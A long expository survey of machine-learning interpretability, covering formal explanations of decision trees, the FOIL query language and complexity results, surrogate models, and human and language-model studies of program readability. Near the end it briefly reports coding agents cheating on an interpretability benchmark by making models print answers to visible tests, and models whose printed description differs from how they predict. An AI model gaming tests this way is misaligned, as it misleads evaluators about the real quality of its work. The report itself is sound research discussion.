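A person who can follow a path through a tree already has a kind of understanding, which Lipton calls simulatability. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev set it aside because, they argue, people making decisions generally have no interest in a model's internal details. That may be true of a doctor treating a patient, but someone who wants to find and correct a mistake in the tree needs the steps. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if comprehensibility depends on succinctness. Later work on formal explanations still includes the path. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) presents a single method that computes "direct" explanations, which follow the path, as well as sufficient and contrastive ones.

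A better objection to relying on the path is that the order of the questions can be arbitrary. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-authored, makes this point. If a model predicts 1 only when two conditions both hold, a tree can ask about either condition first. When the first condition is unknown and the second is false, the prediction has to be 0, but a tree that starts with the first condition can't get past that question. McTavish and colleagues also collected all the trees that were nearly as good as the best one on the Florida re-arrest data. On average there were about 12,800, but only about 2,100 differed in their predictions. The rest repeated the same predictions with different paths.

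Their remedy is to rewrite the tree. They collect all the paths that lead to a prediction and simplify them into the shortest equivalent list of alternatives. Applied to the tic-tac-toe tree, this gives five conditions for predicting a win:

- X holds the centre
- X holds the top left and the bottom left
- X holds the top left and the top right
- X holds the bottom right and the bottom left
- X holds the bottom right and the top right

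In other words, X needs the centre or at least one end of each diagonal, which is hard to see in the original tree. The last condition is the abductive explanation {3, 5}, which a reader can now find by inspection. McTavish and colleagues prove that conditions obtained this way never contain a redundant feature. The shortest list may leave out some irreducible reasons, so they also offer a longer form that includes them all.

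Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, reply that the rewriting can take exponential time. They give a tree with seven yes-or-no features and an input where all seven are 1. The prediction changes if feature 7 changes, or if both features in any of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} change. By duality, each abductive explanation consists of feature 7 and one feature from each pair, so there are eight of them. Each extra pair adds six nodes to the tree and doubles the number of explanations. With 20 pairs, the tree has 123 nodes and the input has over a million explanations.

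Marques-Silva and Ignatiev answer the same questions with fast algorithms that work directly on the tree. McTavish and colleagues had already noted that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves. People are likely to read only trees that small, so the dispute matters more for software than for readers. Both sides agree that a path can contain redundant conditions and that these are worth removing.

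### Which reason should someone get?

When an input has several abductive explanations, the shortest may not be the most useful. For the nineteen-year-old with five prior offences, the shortest is his record. If he were told only that, he might try to get a mistake in the record corrected, but the prediction would stay the same because his age and sex are also enough to produce it. He might also object more strongly to a prediction based on age and sex. Giving him both explanations would be better, but some inputs may have a million, too many for anyone to read, and the definitions give no rule for choosing among them.

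*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats it as well established that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Both views are plausible, but measuring how much a shorter reason helps would take experiments with people. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that even an irreducible reason can be too long for a person to take in.

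### Impossible inputs and almost-certain reasons

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. Siala and colleagues give the example of an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a job and earns more than 50,000. The reason for an approval then has to include both facts, but if we rule out salaries without jobs, the salary alone is enough. Siala and colleagues add such background knowledge to the definition, so that a reason has to hold only for inputs consistent with it. Someone still has to supply this knowledge, and Siala and colleagues note that a user may not know every constraint.

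Another way to relax the guarantee is to require a high probability instead of certainty. In Bassan and colleagues' version, a set of features S is a sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. Suppose X has a 50% chance of holding each of the five squares, independently of the others. If X holds the top right, the tree has an 87.5% chance of predicting a win, so that one feature is a sufficient reason when δ is 85%.

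But the tree predicts a win 78% of the time when we know nothing about the board, so a δ of 75% would allow an explanation with no features. Adding a true fact can also weaken a reason, as when adding that X doesn't hold the centre lowers the probability from 87.5% to 75%. So dropping features one at a time no longer reliably finds an irreducible set. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees, although the exact version is easy.

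They also prove that averaging the probability over all inputs removes this difficulty, because adding a feature can then never lower the average. There are then fast ways to find a set of features that usually determines the model's predictions. Such a set shows what the model relies on in general, but it doesn't explain the prediction for any one person.

### What readable models make easier

In *No silver bullet*, subtitled "interpretable ML models must be explained", Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still favor readable models over black boxes, partly because programs can explain readable models exactly and quickly. In their experiments, each check took a small fraction of a second, even for rule lists, where the problem is hard in theory.

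Bassan and colleagues summarise how hard trees and neural networks are to explain. For a tree, fast algorithms can find an irreducible sufficient reason and the smallest contrastive reason, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. For a neural network, finding even the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard, and finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are harder still.

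Marques-Silva and Ignatiev disagree with Rudin less than it seems. She objects to surrogates because their explanations must be partly wrong, but this objection doesn't apply to an abductive explanation of a tree, which is exact. A court or hospital could use a tree, as Rudin advises, and also take Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's advice to have a program find the reasons for each prediction.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, also argues that readable models and explanations complement each other. Leblanc points out that a readable model doesn't show everything people may want to know about it, such as how an input would have to change to get a different prediction, or which training examples had the most influence. Readability also doesn't establish that a model is fair. A reader can see how a model uses seemingly harmless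 features without knowing how those features relate to race or sex in the population.

### Where the explaining stops

By Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's criterion, a readable model may need explaining, but its explanation does not. The reason for the tic-tac-toe prediction amounts to a one-rule model that predicts a win if X holds the bottom right and the top right. Explaining why this rule predicts a win gives the same two features, because both are necessary.

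People may also want grounds for believing an explanation. Leblanc notes that they can check an explanation of a black box only against other explanations, which need checking too. With a readable model, they can check the explanation against the model itself. To confirm that features 3 and 5 are sufficient, a person only has to verify that every path to "no win" conflicts with at least one of them. This is tedious for a large tree, but it requires no further explanation.

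Knowing why the tree makes a prediction does not show that the prediction is correct. Suppose X holds the top middle, top right and bottom right, and O has won by filling the left column. The tree's input is again (0,0,1,0,1), and it predicts that X has won. Features 3 and 5 fully explain why the tree makes this prediction, but the prediction is wrong. To find out why the tree has this fault, someone would have to look at the training data and the learning algorithm.

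Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model's hidden workings are a problem only when they get in the way of some purpose, which offers a practical way to decide when to stop asking for explanations. For example, doctors use ultrasound machines successfully, though few can explain how the machines work. Grote identifies two main purposes that hidden workings can obstruct in medicine: making sure that a model works on new patients, and helping doctors decide when to overrule it.

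These purposes call for different explanations. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a diagnosis of heart disease may need only the nine test results that guarantee the model's diagnosis, and can judge whether they make medical sense. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs to know whether the model relies on something that won't carry over to the hospital's own patients. Grote cites models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of these models relied on details such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. A list of sufficient features could expose such a fault, but only to someone who knew that those features had nothing to do with the disease.

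## Logical languages for asking questions of a model

An abductive explanation answers one fixed question about one prediction, but people have many other questions. A bank may want to know whether its model would ever lend to a married person without children, or whether any decision could depend on an applicant's sex. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposed a language for writing such questions. The user states the question, and a program works out the answer from the model, much as a database system answers a query.

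### The language FOIL

The language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), deals with models that take n yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. Its variables stand for partial instances, which are lists of n values, each 1, 0 or ⊥ (unknown). A list with no unknowns is a full instance, which the model can classify. For the tic-tac-toe tree, (⊥,⊥,1,⊥,1) covers every board on which X holds the bottom right and the top right.

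FOIL has two basic predicates:

- Pos(x) is true if x is a full instance and the model answers "yes" to it.
- x ⊆ y is true if y has the same value as x wherever x has a known value.

So (⊥,⊥,1,⊥,1) ⊆ (0,0,1,0,1). Users combine these predicates with "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "exactly when" (↔), "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). For example, Full(x) means that x has no unknowns left to fill in:

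Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y)

If the fifth of a bank's seven features is having children and the sixth is being married, its question about married people without children is

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥,0,1,⊥) ⊆ x)

In principle, a program could evaluate a formula by trying every partial instance for every variable. Five features give only 243 partial instances, but 50 give about 7 × 10²³, so a practical method has to use the model's structure instead.

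### Two queries

This formula is true if the known values in y are enough to guarantee the model's answer to x:

SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

The formula is true when x is a complete input, y is part of x, and every way of filling in y's missing values gets the same answer as x. For the tic-tac-toe tree, it is true when x is (0,0,1,0,1) and y is (⊥,⊥,1,⊥,1).

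The second query concerns the whole model. Suppose some features, such as sex, are protected. By one simple definition, a model is biased if two people who differ only in protected features can get different answers:

∃x ∃y [Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ Match(x, y) ∧ (Pos(x) ↔ ¬Pos(y))]

Match(x, y) means that x and y agree on every unprotected feature. FOIL can express this using only ⊆. For example, an applicant has a stable job exactly when the applicant's list extends the partial instance whose only known value is a 1 for "stable job".

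The re-arrest tree is biased with respect to sex, because it makes different predictions for a nineteen-year-old man and a nineteen-year-old woman who each have one prior offence. It is not biased with respect to race, which it never uses, even though age and criminal record are correlated with race. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of bias misses many kinds of unfairness.

### A hard question about a small tree

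Both queries are easy to answer for a decision tree, but some short FOIL queries are not. Call an input stable if changing any one feature leaves the answer the same. Someone might want to know whether a partial description x fits any input that gets a stable "yes":

∃y (x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y) ∧ Stable(y))

Arenas and colleagues prove that this question is NP-hard for decision trees. Like Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's proof about rule lists, theirs starts from the problem of making every clause in a set true. They build a tree with one switch for each clause and one feature for each variable. The tree tests the switches in order. At the first switch that is off, it checks the corresponding clause and answers "yes" if the clause is true. If every switch is on, it answers "yes" without checking any clause.

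Let x be the partial instance with every switch on and every variable unknown. While the switches are on, the tree answers "yes" whatever values the variables take, so changing a variable makes no difference. But turning off one switch makes the tree check that switch's clause. The "yes" is therefore stable only if every clause is true, so finding a stable "yes" means finding values that make every clause true. The tree needs only a few nodes per clause, so the difficulty doesn't come from its size.

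The same proof covers ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs). These resemble trees, but their branches can merge, and they test features in the same order on every path.

### Which queries are fast

For trees and OBDDs, a program can answer any FOIL query that uses only "there is" or only "for every" in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Queries that use only "there is" can't express Full(x), so Arenas and colleagues tried adding it as a predicate. They also added AllPos(x), which means that every completion of x gets a "yes", and AllNeg(x), which means that every completion gets a "no".

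With these additions, some "there is" queries become NP-hard for trees. One such query is whether an applicant can choose values for certain features so that the model outputs "yes" whatever the values of the others. This is easy to determine for a perceptron, a linear model that adds up the weights of the features that are present and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the weights are 4, 3 and −2, the threshold is 4, and the applicant controls the first two features. If both are present, the total is 7, or 5 if the third is present too, so the applicant can guarantee a "yes".

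The bias query, by contrast, is easier for decision trees than for perceptrons. A program can check a tree by comparing every "yes" leaf with every "no" leaf. The tree is biased if the paths to some such pair do not conflict on any unprotected feature. For perceptrons, the query is NP-hard. Suppose the unprotected features have weights 3, 5 and 8, the protected feature has weight 1, and the threshold is 12. The protected feature matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. No known method always finds such a combination quickly when there are hundreds of weights with many digits.

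Arenas and colleagues did find one kind of model on which every FOIL query is fast to evaluate, an OBDD that tests every feature on every path and has at most a fixed number of nodes per feature.

### Cost as a measure of interpretability

People often say that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, but they rarely define the comparison. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed using the cost of answering questions. For a given question, they count one class of models as more interpretable than another if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first. They compared decision trees (including versions with merging branches), perceptrons and neural networks:

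| Question | Trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Are these feature values sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | fast | harder than NP-complete |
| How many completions get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

coNP-complete problems have "no" answers that are easy to check, but no known fast solution. #P-complete problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete problems, and researchers believe they are harder.

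A program can easily find the smallest set of features that guarantees a perceptron's answer by ranking the features by how much they contribute to it. Suppose four features are all present, with weights 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 7. The first feature alone guarantees a total of only 6, but the first two guarantee 9, so two features are the fewest that suffice. Counting the combinations that reach the threshold is harder because there can be many of them, but a program can quickly compute a close approximation for a perceptron. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do the same for neural networks.

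The results support the common view that networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models, but which of the latter two is easier depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks on the smallest change that alters the answer. Ordinary complexity classes could not separate them, because the question is already NP-complete for networks with a few layers. With a finer classification, they showed that the question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, assuming the classification's levels really differ. The result applies to networks whose weights have limited precision.

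*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) later used the approach to compare questions about single predictions with questions about whole models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extended it to ensembles and additive models.

### Do cheap answers make a model interpretable?

Barceló and colleagues point out that their measure covers only the worst case and depends on which questions someone picks, and they do not claim it is definitive. Unlike most definitions of interpretability, it also makes no reference to people.

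Some questions can be answered quickly even about a model too large for anyone to read, because polynomial time is relative to the model's size. For example, a program can quickly check whether some feature values are sufficient to determine a decision tree's prediction, even if the tree has 10,000 nodes. An NP-complete question may also be trivial to answer when the model is a rule list with three rules.

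Some questions about neural networks also take little computation to answer. *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) contrasts querying a network as a function from inputs to outputs with querying it as a graph of neurons and weights. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) discusses FO(SUM), a language for querying the graph that adds sums to first-order logic. Its variables range over neurons, so in a network with 1,000 neurons each variable has only 1,000 possible values. One query finds the connections that are useless for a given input by recomputing the output with each connection removed in turn and checking whether the output changes.

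Every FO(SUM) query is fast to evaluate, but this doesn't make the network readable, because questions about everything the network might do can still be very hard to answer. For example, determining whether a network ever gives a nonzero output is NP-complete, even if it has only one input and one output.

FO(SUM) also can't express any informative question that depends only on the function a network computes if networks can have any depth. This is because FO(SUM) can detect only local patterns, and stretching a connection into a long chain of neurons can change those patterns without changing the function. FO(SUM) can express much more when the depth is fixed. If the number of inputs is fixed too, it can compute the exact integral of the network's output over a range of inputs. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) adds recursion, which removes the limit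 on depth. Even without multiplication inside the recursion, the language can express every question about a network's function that can be answered in polynomial time, provided that a suitably simplified version of the network's weights stays within certain bounds.

The amount of computation needed to answer questions about a model seems best understood as a measure of what a computer can find out about the model. This is a different property from readability, though it can matter as much to someone who only wants the answer.

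### Later languages and running times

FOIL turned out to be too limited in what it can express and too hard to evaluate. Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* that it can't express "y is the smallest sufficient reason for x", even for decision trees. Their proof uses a tree that outputs "yes" if the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. An input of all 1s has two abductive explanations, one with n features and one with p. When n and p are large enough, a formula with a fixed number of nested quantifiers can't distinguish p = n from p = n + 1. Some FOIL queries are also much harder than NP-complete problems, even for decision trees.

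The new language adds a predicate that compares how many known values two partial instances have. It also restricts the use of "for every" and "there is" so that a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of clauses, can handle the computationally hard part of answering a query. To find a smallest sufficient reason, the solver finds any sufficient reason, then repeatedly searches for one with fewer features until none exists. The number of rounds grows only moderately with the number of features.

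Users can also define what counts as the best reason. They can ask for a reason that applies to two people at once, one that differs from the reason they already have, or the best reason when the comparison ignores sex. This helps when a prediction has many abductive explanations and the shortest is not the most useful.

Arenas and colleagues demonstrated the language on trees with 500 leaves that recognise handwritten digits from 784 black or white pixels. The smallest sufficient reason for one image of a 1 was a slanted white stripe with black pixels around it. For an image of a 3, changing one pixel was enough to change the answer. Reversing every pixel in an image of an 8 did not change the answer. These facts would be hard to find by reading 500 leaves, although the reversed 8 is unlike any image the tree would normally receive.

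The measured running times are short:

- The 2021 prototype answered 60 random queries about 24 trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features. It took 0.21 seconds on average and never more than 2.5 seconds, on a personal computer with 2 GB of memory. These trees came from random data.
- On trees with up to 400 leaves, trained on real records of school students, the same prototype answered each of 20 handwritten queries in under a second.
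- The 2023 program took seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features, again trained on random data.

The student records included numbers such as age, which the prototype converted to yes-or-no features. If a tree splits age at 16 and 24 and the query uses 18, four age ranges are enough for this conversion. The 2023 program handles only yes-or-no features and does not cover its whole language, because one step that is fast in theory would take far too long in practice.

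*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach beyond trees. Its language works with any class of yes-or-no models for which a program can quickly check AllPos and AllNeg, including some kinds of logical circuit. Each query then needs a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, however large the model is. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because checking AllPos for them is coNP-complete.

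### Asking a surrogate instead

Someone who wants exact answers about a network might therefore fit a tree to it and query the tree. The answers will be exact for the tree, but they hold for the network only where the two agree.

Even when a tree has high fidelity to a network, a guarantee proved for the tree may not hold for the network. Suppose both take 50 yes-or-no features and agree on 99.9% of all possible inputs, and a solver proves that ten feature values guarantee a "yes" from the tree. Only one input in 1,024, just under 0.1%, has those ten values, so the network could output "no" for all such inputs and the fidelity could still be 99.9%.

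Some answers about the tree are easy to check on the network. If a solver finds two people whom the tree treats differently because of their sex, anyone with access to the network can run it on the same two people. If the network also treats them differently, it is biased, even if the tree describes it badly elsewhere. The network may not behave as the tree did. In Pong, it did not lose from the starting position where the tree lost.

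If the solver finds no such pair, or proves that some values are sufficient, its answer covers every input in some region, so a single run of the network can't confirm it. Shorter reasons are harder to check because they cover larger regions. With 50 binary features, a reason that fixes 40 leaves 1,024 inputs, few enough to run the network on all of them, but a reason that fixes ten leaves about 1.1 trillion.

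Proportions transfer more reliably from the tree to the network. If the tree outputs "yes" for 80% of the inputs in a region, and the two models' outputs differ on at most 2% of those inputs, the network must output "yes" for between 78% and 82% of them. A random sample from the region gives an estimate of how often the outputs differ.

In their 2021 paper, Arenas and colleagues suggest giving each model its own version of Pos, so that users can ask directly whether two models ever disagree:

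∃x [Full(x) ∧ (Pos₁(x) ↔ ¬Pos₂(x))]

For two trees, a program can answer this by comparing their leaves. For a tree and a network, it can be as hard as a question about the network alone. If the tree always outputs "no", for example, the query becomes whether the network ever outputs "yes", which is NP-complete.

The answer to a FOIL query depends only on a model's predictions. If someone proves that a surrogate and a model always agree, as Hara and Watanabe did for some of their rules, every FOIL answer about one is therefore true of the other. FOIL queries can't show whether P or Q matches the steps inside a network, because the two programs compute the same function by different steps.

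## Whether people understand the programs

A computer can answer questions about a program that no person could follow, so readability needs evidence of its own. Being a program is not enough. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, point out that a neural network is a program too, written in a language whose instructions add layers and neurons. In Python, a typical neuron with two inputs takes two lines:

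```
h = 0.8*x1 - 1.3*x2 + 0.2
if h < 0: h = 0
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can read these lines, but a large network repeats them millions of times with different numbers.

Researchers who produce programs to control agents have mostly supported their claims of readability by printing a few examples. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, argue that people can trust their robot programs more easily because they can simply read them. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that decide how to order jobs. One of them applies a certain scheduling rule if

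1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

The paper interprets this as favouring the rule when many operations are available (AO) and their times vary little (ST), but leaves studies with people to future work.

### Rating a program and predicting what it does

Bashir and colleagues ran two studies with people from computer science departments. In one, 33 people read programs for Karel, a robot that moves around a grid and puts down markers. In the other, 60 people read programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game. The programs came from automatic search and were of a kind that earlier papers called interpretable. After a tutorial and some review questions, participants rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5, then chose the video that showed what the program does.

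Here are two of the Karel programs in plain words:

```
STAIR CLIMBING
while there is no marker here:
    turn left; move; turn right; move

TOPPING OFF
move
repeat 10 times:
    if there is a marker here:
        while the right side is clear: move; move
        put down a marker
        while the left side is not clear:
            turn left; move; turn left; move; turn right
    move
```

Each pass through the stair-climbing loop moves the robot one square to its left and one square forward, up one stair. The other program should add a second marker wherever there is one in the bottom row. The robot starts in the bottom left corner. If it faces along the row, there is always a wall on its right and open space on its left, so neither of the two inner loops runs. The robot just walks along the row and doubles the markers. A reader has to work this out from the layout of the grid, because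 nothing in the code shows that those loops never run.

| Karel task | Lines | Mean rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs to a marker | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Find a marker in a maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Mark the four corners | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Put a marker in every square | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |
| Top off the markers | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |

People guessing among four videos would be right 25% of the time, so the 31% who were right about the last program could mean that hardly anyone understood it.

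For MicroRTS, Bashir and colleagues used two programs and a longer copy of each with useless code added. Some of the added code tells soldiers to harvest resources, which the game ignores because only workers can harvest. Both original programs had an average rating of 3.90. The longer copies got 3.40 and 3.19, both statistically significant drops. Correct choices fell from 56% to 49% for one program and from 59% to 40% for the other, but neither drop was significant. The 19-point drop is large, though, and the study may have been too small to confirm it, so useless code may make programs harder to understand as well as making them feel harder.

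### Feeling that you understand

People gave the program that marks every square the lowest rating, but they predicted its behavior much better than that of the topping-off program. Some participants said they could easily rule out some of the videos for the program that marks every square, which would raise its score without showing that they understood it. The ratings are limited too, because participants gave them before they tried to predict anything, when they knew only whether the lines made sense. Every line of the topping-off program makes sense, but the robot's behavior is still hard to predict.

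Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, found a similar mismatch among 231 people who predicted a simulated car's next moves on a highway. Each person watched four short clips and made predictions first without an explanation of the car's policy, then with one. The policy was the same for everyone, but the explanation took one of four forms: a decision tree, if-else code, text generated from the tree, or a simplified version of that text. People with the tree got more predictions right than people with either kind of text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the code, and they found the code the hardest to use, with one participant calling the code "functionally useless".

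The tree and the code contained the same logic, so the layout must have made the code harder to use. Only 46 participants reported any experience of computer science. People with more experience did better with the code and rated it more highly, compared with the text, so a study of programmers might well have ranked the four forms differently. Before the test, some participants watched the car crash and others watched it reach the finish. Those who saw the crash liked the explained car less but predicted its moves just as well.

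People's opinions of a program sometimes match their test results. In a small study in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people did better with logic programs they found helpful. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), however, 20 people answered questions about a team of agents better with a new kind of summary but showed little preference for it, perhaps because the alternative looked like a familiar flowchart. Since ratings can be higher or lower than performance would suggest, a high rating is weak evidence that people can use a program.

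Even people who predict a model well may not know its rule. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 of the people who received fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of an AI's outputs, but only 12 of those 23 could state its rule. Nine stated a wrong rule, and two saw no pattern. When the explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but nine of those 17 predicted less than 80% of the outputs. The researchers' marking may explain some of this, since a brief mention of "peaks" in the data could count as a correct rule.

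### Following a small tree

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested people on surrogates for small neural networks that classify mushrooms or wines from six measurements. Some of the 340 participants got a decision tree two or three questions deep, others got the weights of a linear model, and others got a mixture. The researchers called the two answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

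People who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wines. When they had to remember the tree, both figures fell to 64%. Guessing would get 50%, and following the tree perfectly would get 90%, because the researchers had chosen cases on which the tree agreed with the network 90% of the time. So people made a fair number of mistakes even with a tiny tree in front of them. The general public would probably do worse, since these participants had passed a comprehension check that another 300 people failed.

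Neither the tree nor the weights were always better. People did better with the tree on mushrooms when they could see the explanation (79% against 66%), but better with the weights on wines when they worked from memory (72% against 64%). In an earlier round of interviews, people with the tree described tracing it from the top and sometimes misremembering a threshold. People with the weights often ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which measurements pushed the answer each way.

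Participants then had to change one measurement, by as little as possible, so that the network would give the other answer. For wines, they succeeded 27% of the time with the tree and 44% with the weights. A program can use a tree to find the smallest such change quickly and exactly, but people took shortcuts. Some always changed the measurement at the top of the tree, and others repeated an earlier change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a computer model of the participants to estimate that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of cases.

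Readers' mistakes explain only part of the low success rate. The researchers counted a change as successful if it altered the network's answer. Someone who moved the alcohol level just past the tree's threshold would have changed the tree's answer, but the network might switch at a different level. In the computer model, going further past the threshold worked better, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues take as a sign that the surrogates and the networks switch at quite different points. To separate readers' mistakes from this mismatch, researchers could also check whether each change altered the surrogate's answer.

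People can sometimes use a program to improve an agent. Trivedi and colleagues had participants edit robot programs that did poorly on three tasks, including topping off and marking the corners, and the edited programs did better. Editing is a more practical test than choosing a video, but someone who knows what the robot should do can replace a bad part without understanding it.

People may also need little understanding to follow a program by hand. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ask people to use a surrogate to work out what an agent will do in an Atari game. The surrogate's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. A person can check whether the seventh number is above a threshold without knowing what it measures.

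### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Among their 40,000 distilled policies, trees were more readable than small networks by running time, but networks could score better on size. For example, a balanced tree with 127 questions asks only seven of them before it chooses an action. A network with two inputs, four hidden units and one output is shorter to write down, with just 17 numbers, but slower to run because it uses all of them every time, in 12 multiplications and several additions.

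The form that best balanced readability and reward also depended on the task. By either measure, it was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

Kohler and colleagues had no human participants, so they compared their results with earlier work. Their running-time results agree with older user studies in which people found trees easier than equations. Their size results agree with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. This is a lenient test, because the results would have agreed with either the user studies or Lipton's argument whichever form had scored better.

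The two measures also miss much of what makes a program easy or hard for a person to understand. Most people find it harder to multiply by 30.83 than to compare two numbers, but a processor does both almost equally easily. Shortening "velocity" to "v" saves bytes but makes a program less clear. Idle loops take little running time, but a reader has to work out that they are idle. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need more work to handle loops whose length depends on the situation, and that a person supervising an agent might have to read the policy again at every step.

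Bashir and colleagues show that size can be misleading by comparing ordinary C programs with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. An ordinary program that sorts letters has 16 lines, and the contest entry that does the same has four. Length is more informative when programs are written in the same style, as in the Karel study, where people gave the two shortest programs much higher ratings than the other three.

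### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues propose a different replacement for human readers, based on whether a plain description of a program is enough to rebuild it:

1. A language model reads the program and describes in everyday words how the agent behaves.
2. Another model checks that the description contains no programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. If it does, the first model tries again.
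3. A third model writes a new program from the description alone, given the rules of the programming language.
4. The score is the share of situations in which the two programs choose the same action, averaged over five attempts.

GPT-4 filled every role. In one attempt at the maze program, it described the robot as turning right whenever it can and otherwise turning left until the way ahead is clear. The rebuilt program had different lines but behaved identically to the original. Adding a lot of useless code lowered the average score from 0.72 to 0.58 for MicroRTS and from 0.33 to 0.09 for Karel.

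Bashir and colleagues then compared the scores with what people had said and done:

| Correlation of the score with | Karel | MicroRTS |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0.447 | 0.278 |
| Correct choices of video | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The correlations with correct choices could not have been much higher, because people who read the same program gave different answers, and no score for the program can predict those differences. Even a score that exactly matched the percentage of people who got each program right would have a correlation of only about 0.31 for Karel and 0.15 for MicroRTS.

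The small number of programs is a bigger problem. There were five for Karel and four for MicroRTS, two of which were altered copies of the others. Testing so few programs can't show that the score would rank new ones correctly, however many people take part. The score was also almost the same for the three hardest Karel programs, between 0.01 and 0.05, although the share of correct choices for them ranged from 31% to 66%. Still, it did better than asking GPT-4 to rate the programs directly, which gave ratings with correlations between −0.16 and 0.02 with people's ratings and choices.

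Familiar programs may get scores that are too high. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary C programs that Bashir and colleagues tried and none of the unreadable versions. But a model that recognises a sorting program can write another from memory, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the original was clear. Bashir and colleagues also warn that a language model may have more or less knowledge than the people who will read the program. They advise against searching for programs that maximise the score, because the model that describes the program might learn to do so in words that only another model could use.

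### Language models as readers

Language models increasingly read programs to carry out their own tasks, so researchers have begun to design predictive models that language models can read. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 200 tests in which GPT-4o sees only a printed description of a fitted model and answers questions such as what the model predicts for a certain input. On the 157 held-out tests, GPT-4o passed 69% for ordinary linear regression, 66% for a small tree and 17% for TabPFN, a neural network that predicted better than either. In one example, GPT-4o could use a linear equation to make predictions but failed to find the input that would produce a chosen output. People had trouble with the same kind of question in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study.

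Coding agents then tried to invent models that predict well and also pass the tests. One model predicted nearly as well as TabPFN and passed 71% of the tests. The agents cheated on some of the others by making the models print answers to the tests they could see.

Many of the honest models have a subtler problem, because the agents designed the printed description separately from the model. The model that passed 71%, for instance, prints a simplified equation but predicts with a more precise one. The description is itself a surrogate for the model, so a reader who understands it perfectly may still be wrong about the model.

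Singh, Tan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects readability for people. It may reflect this less well as language models improve. Bashir and colleagues expected any neural network to get a low score from their method, because nobody could describe an agent's behaviour from its weights. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since worked out from the weights how Goworek and colleagues' unusually sparse Breakout network plays. A model that can do this might also describe and rebuild the network, which would then score as readable under the method.

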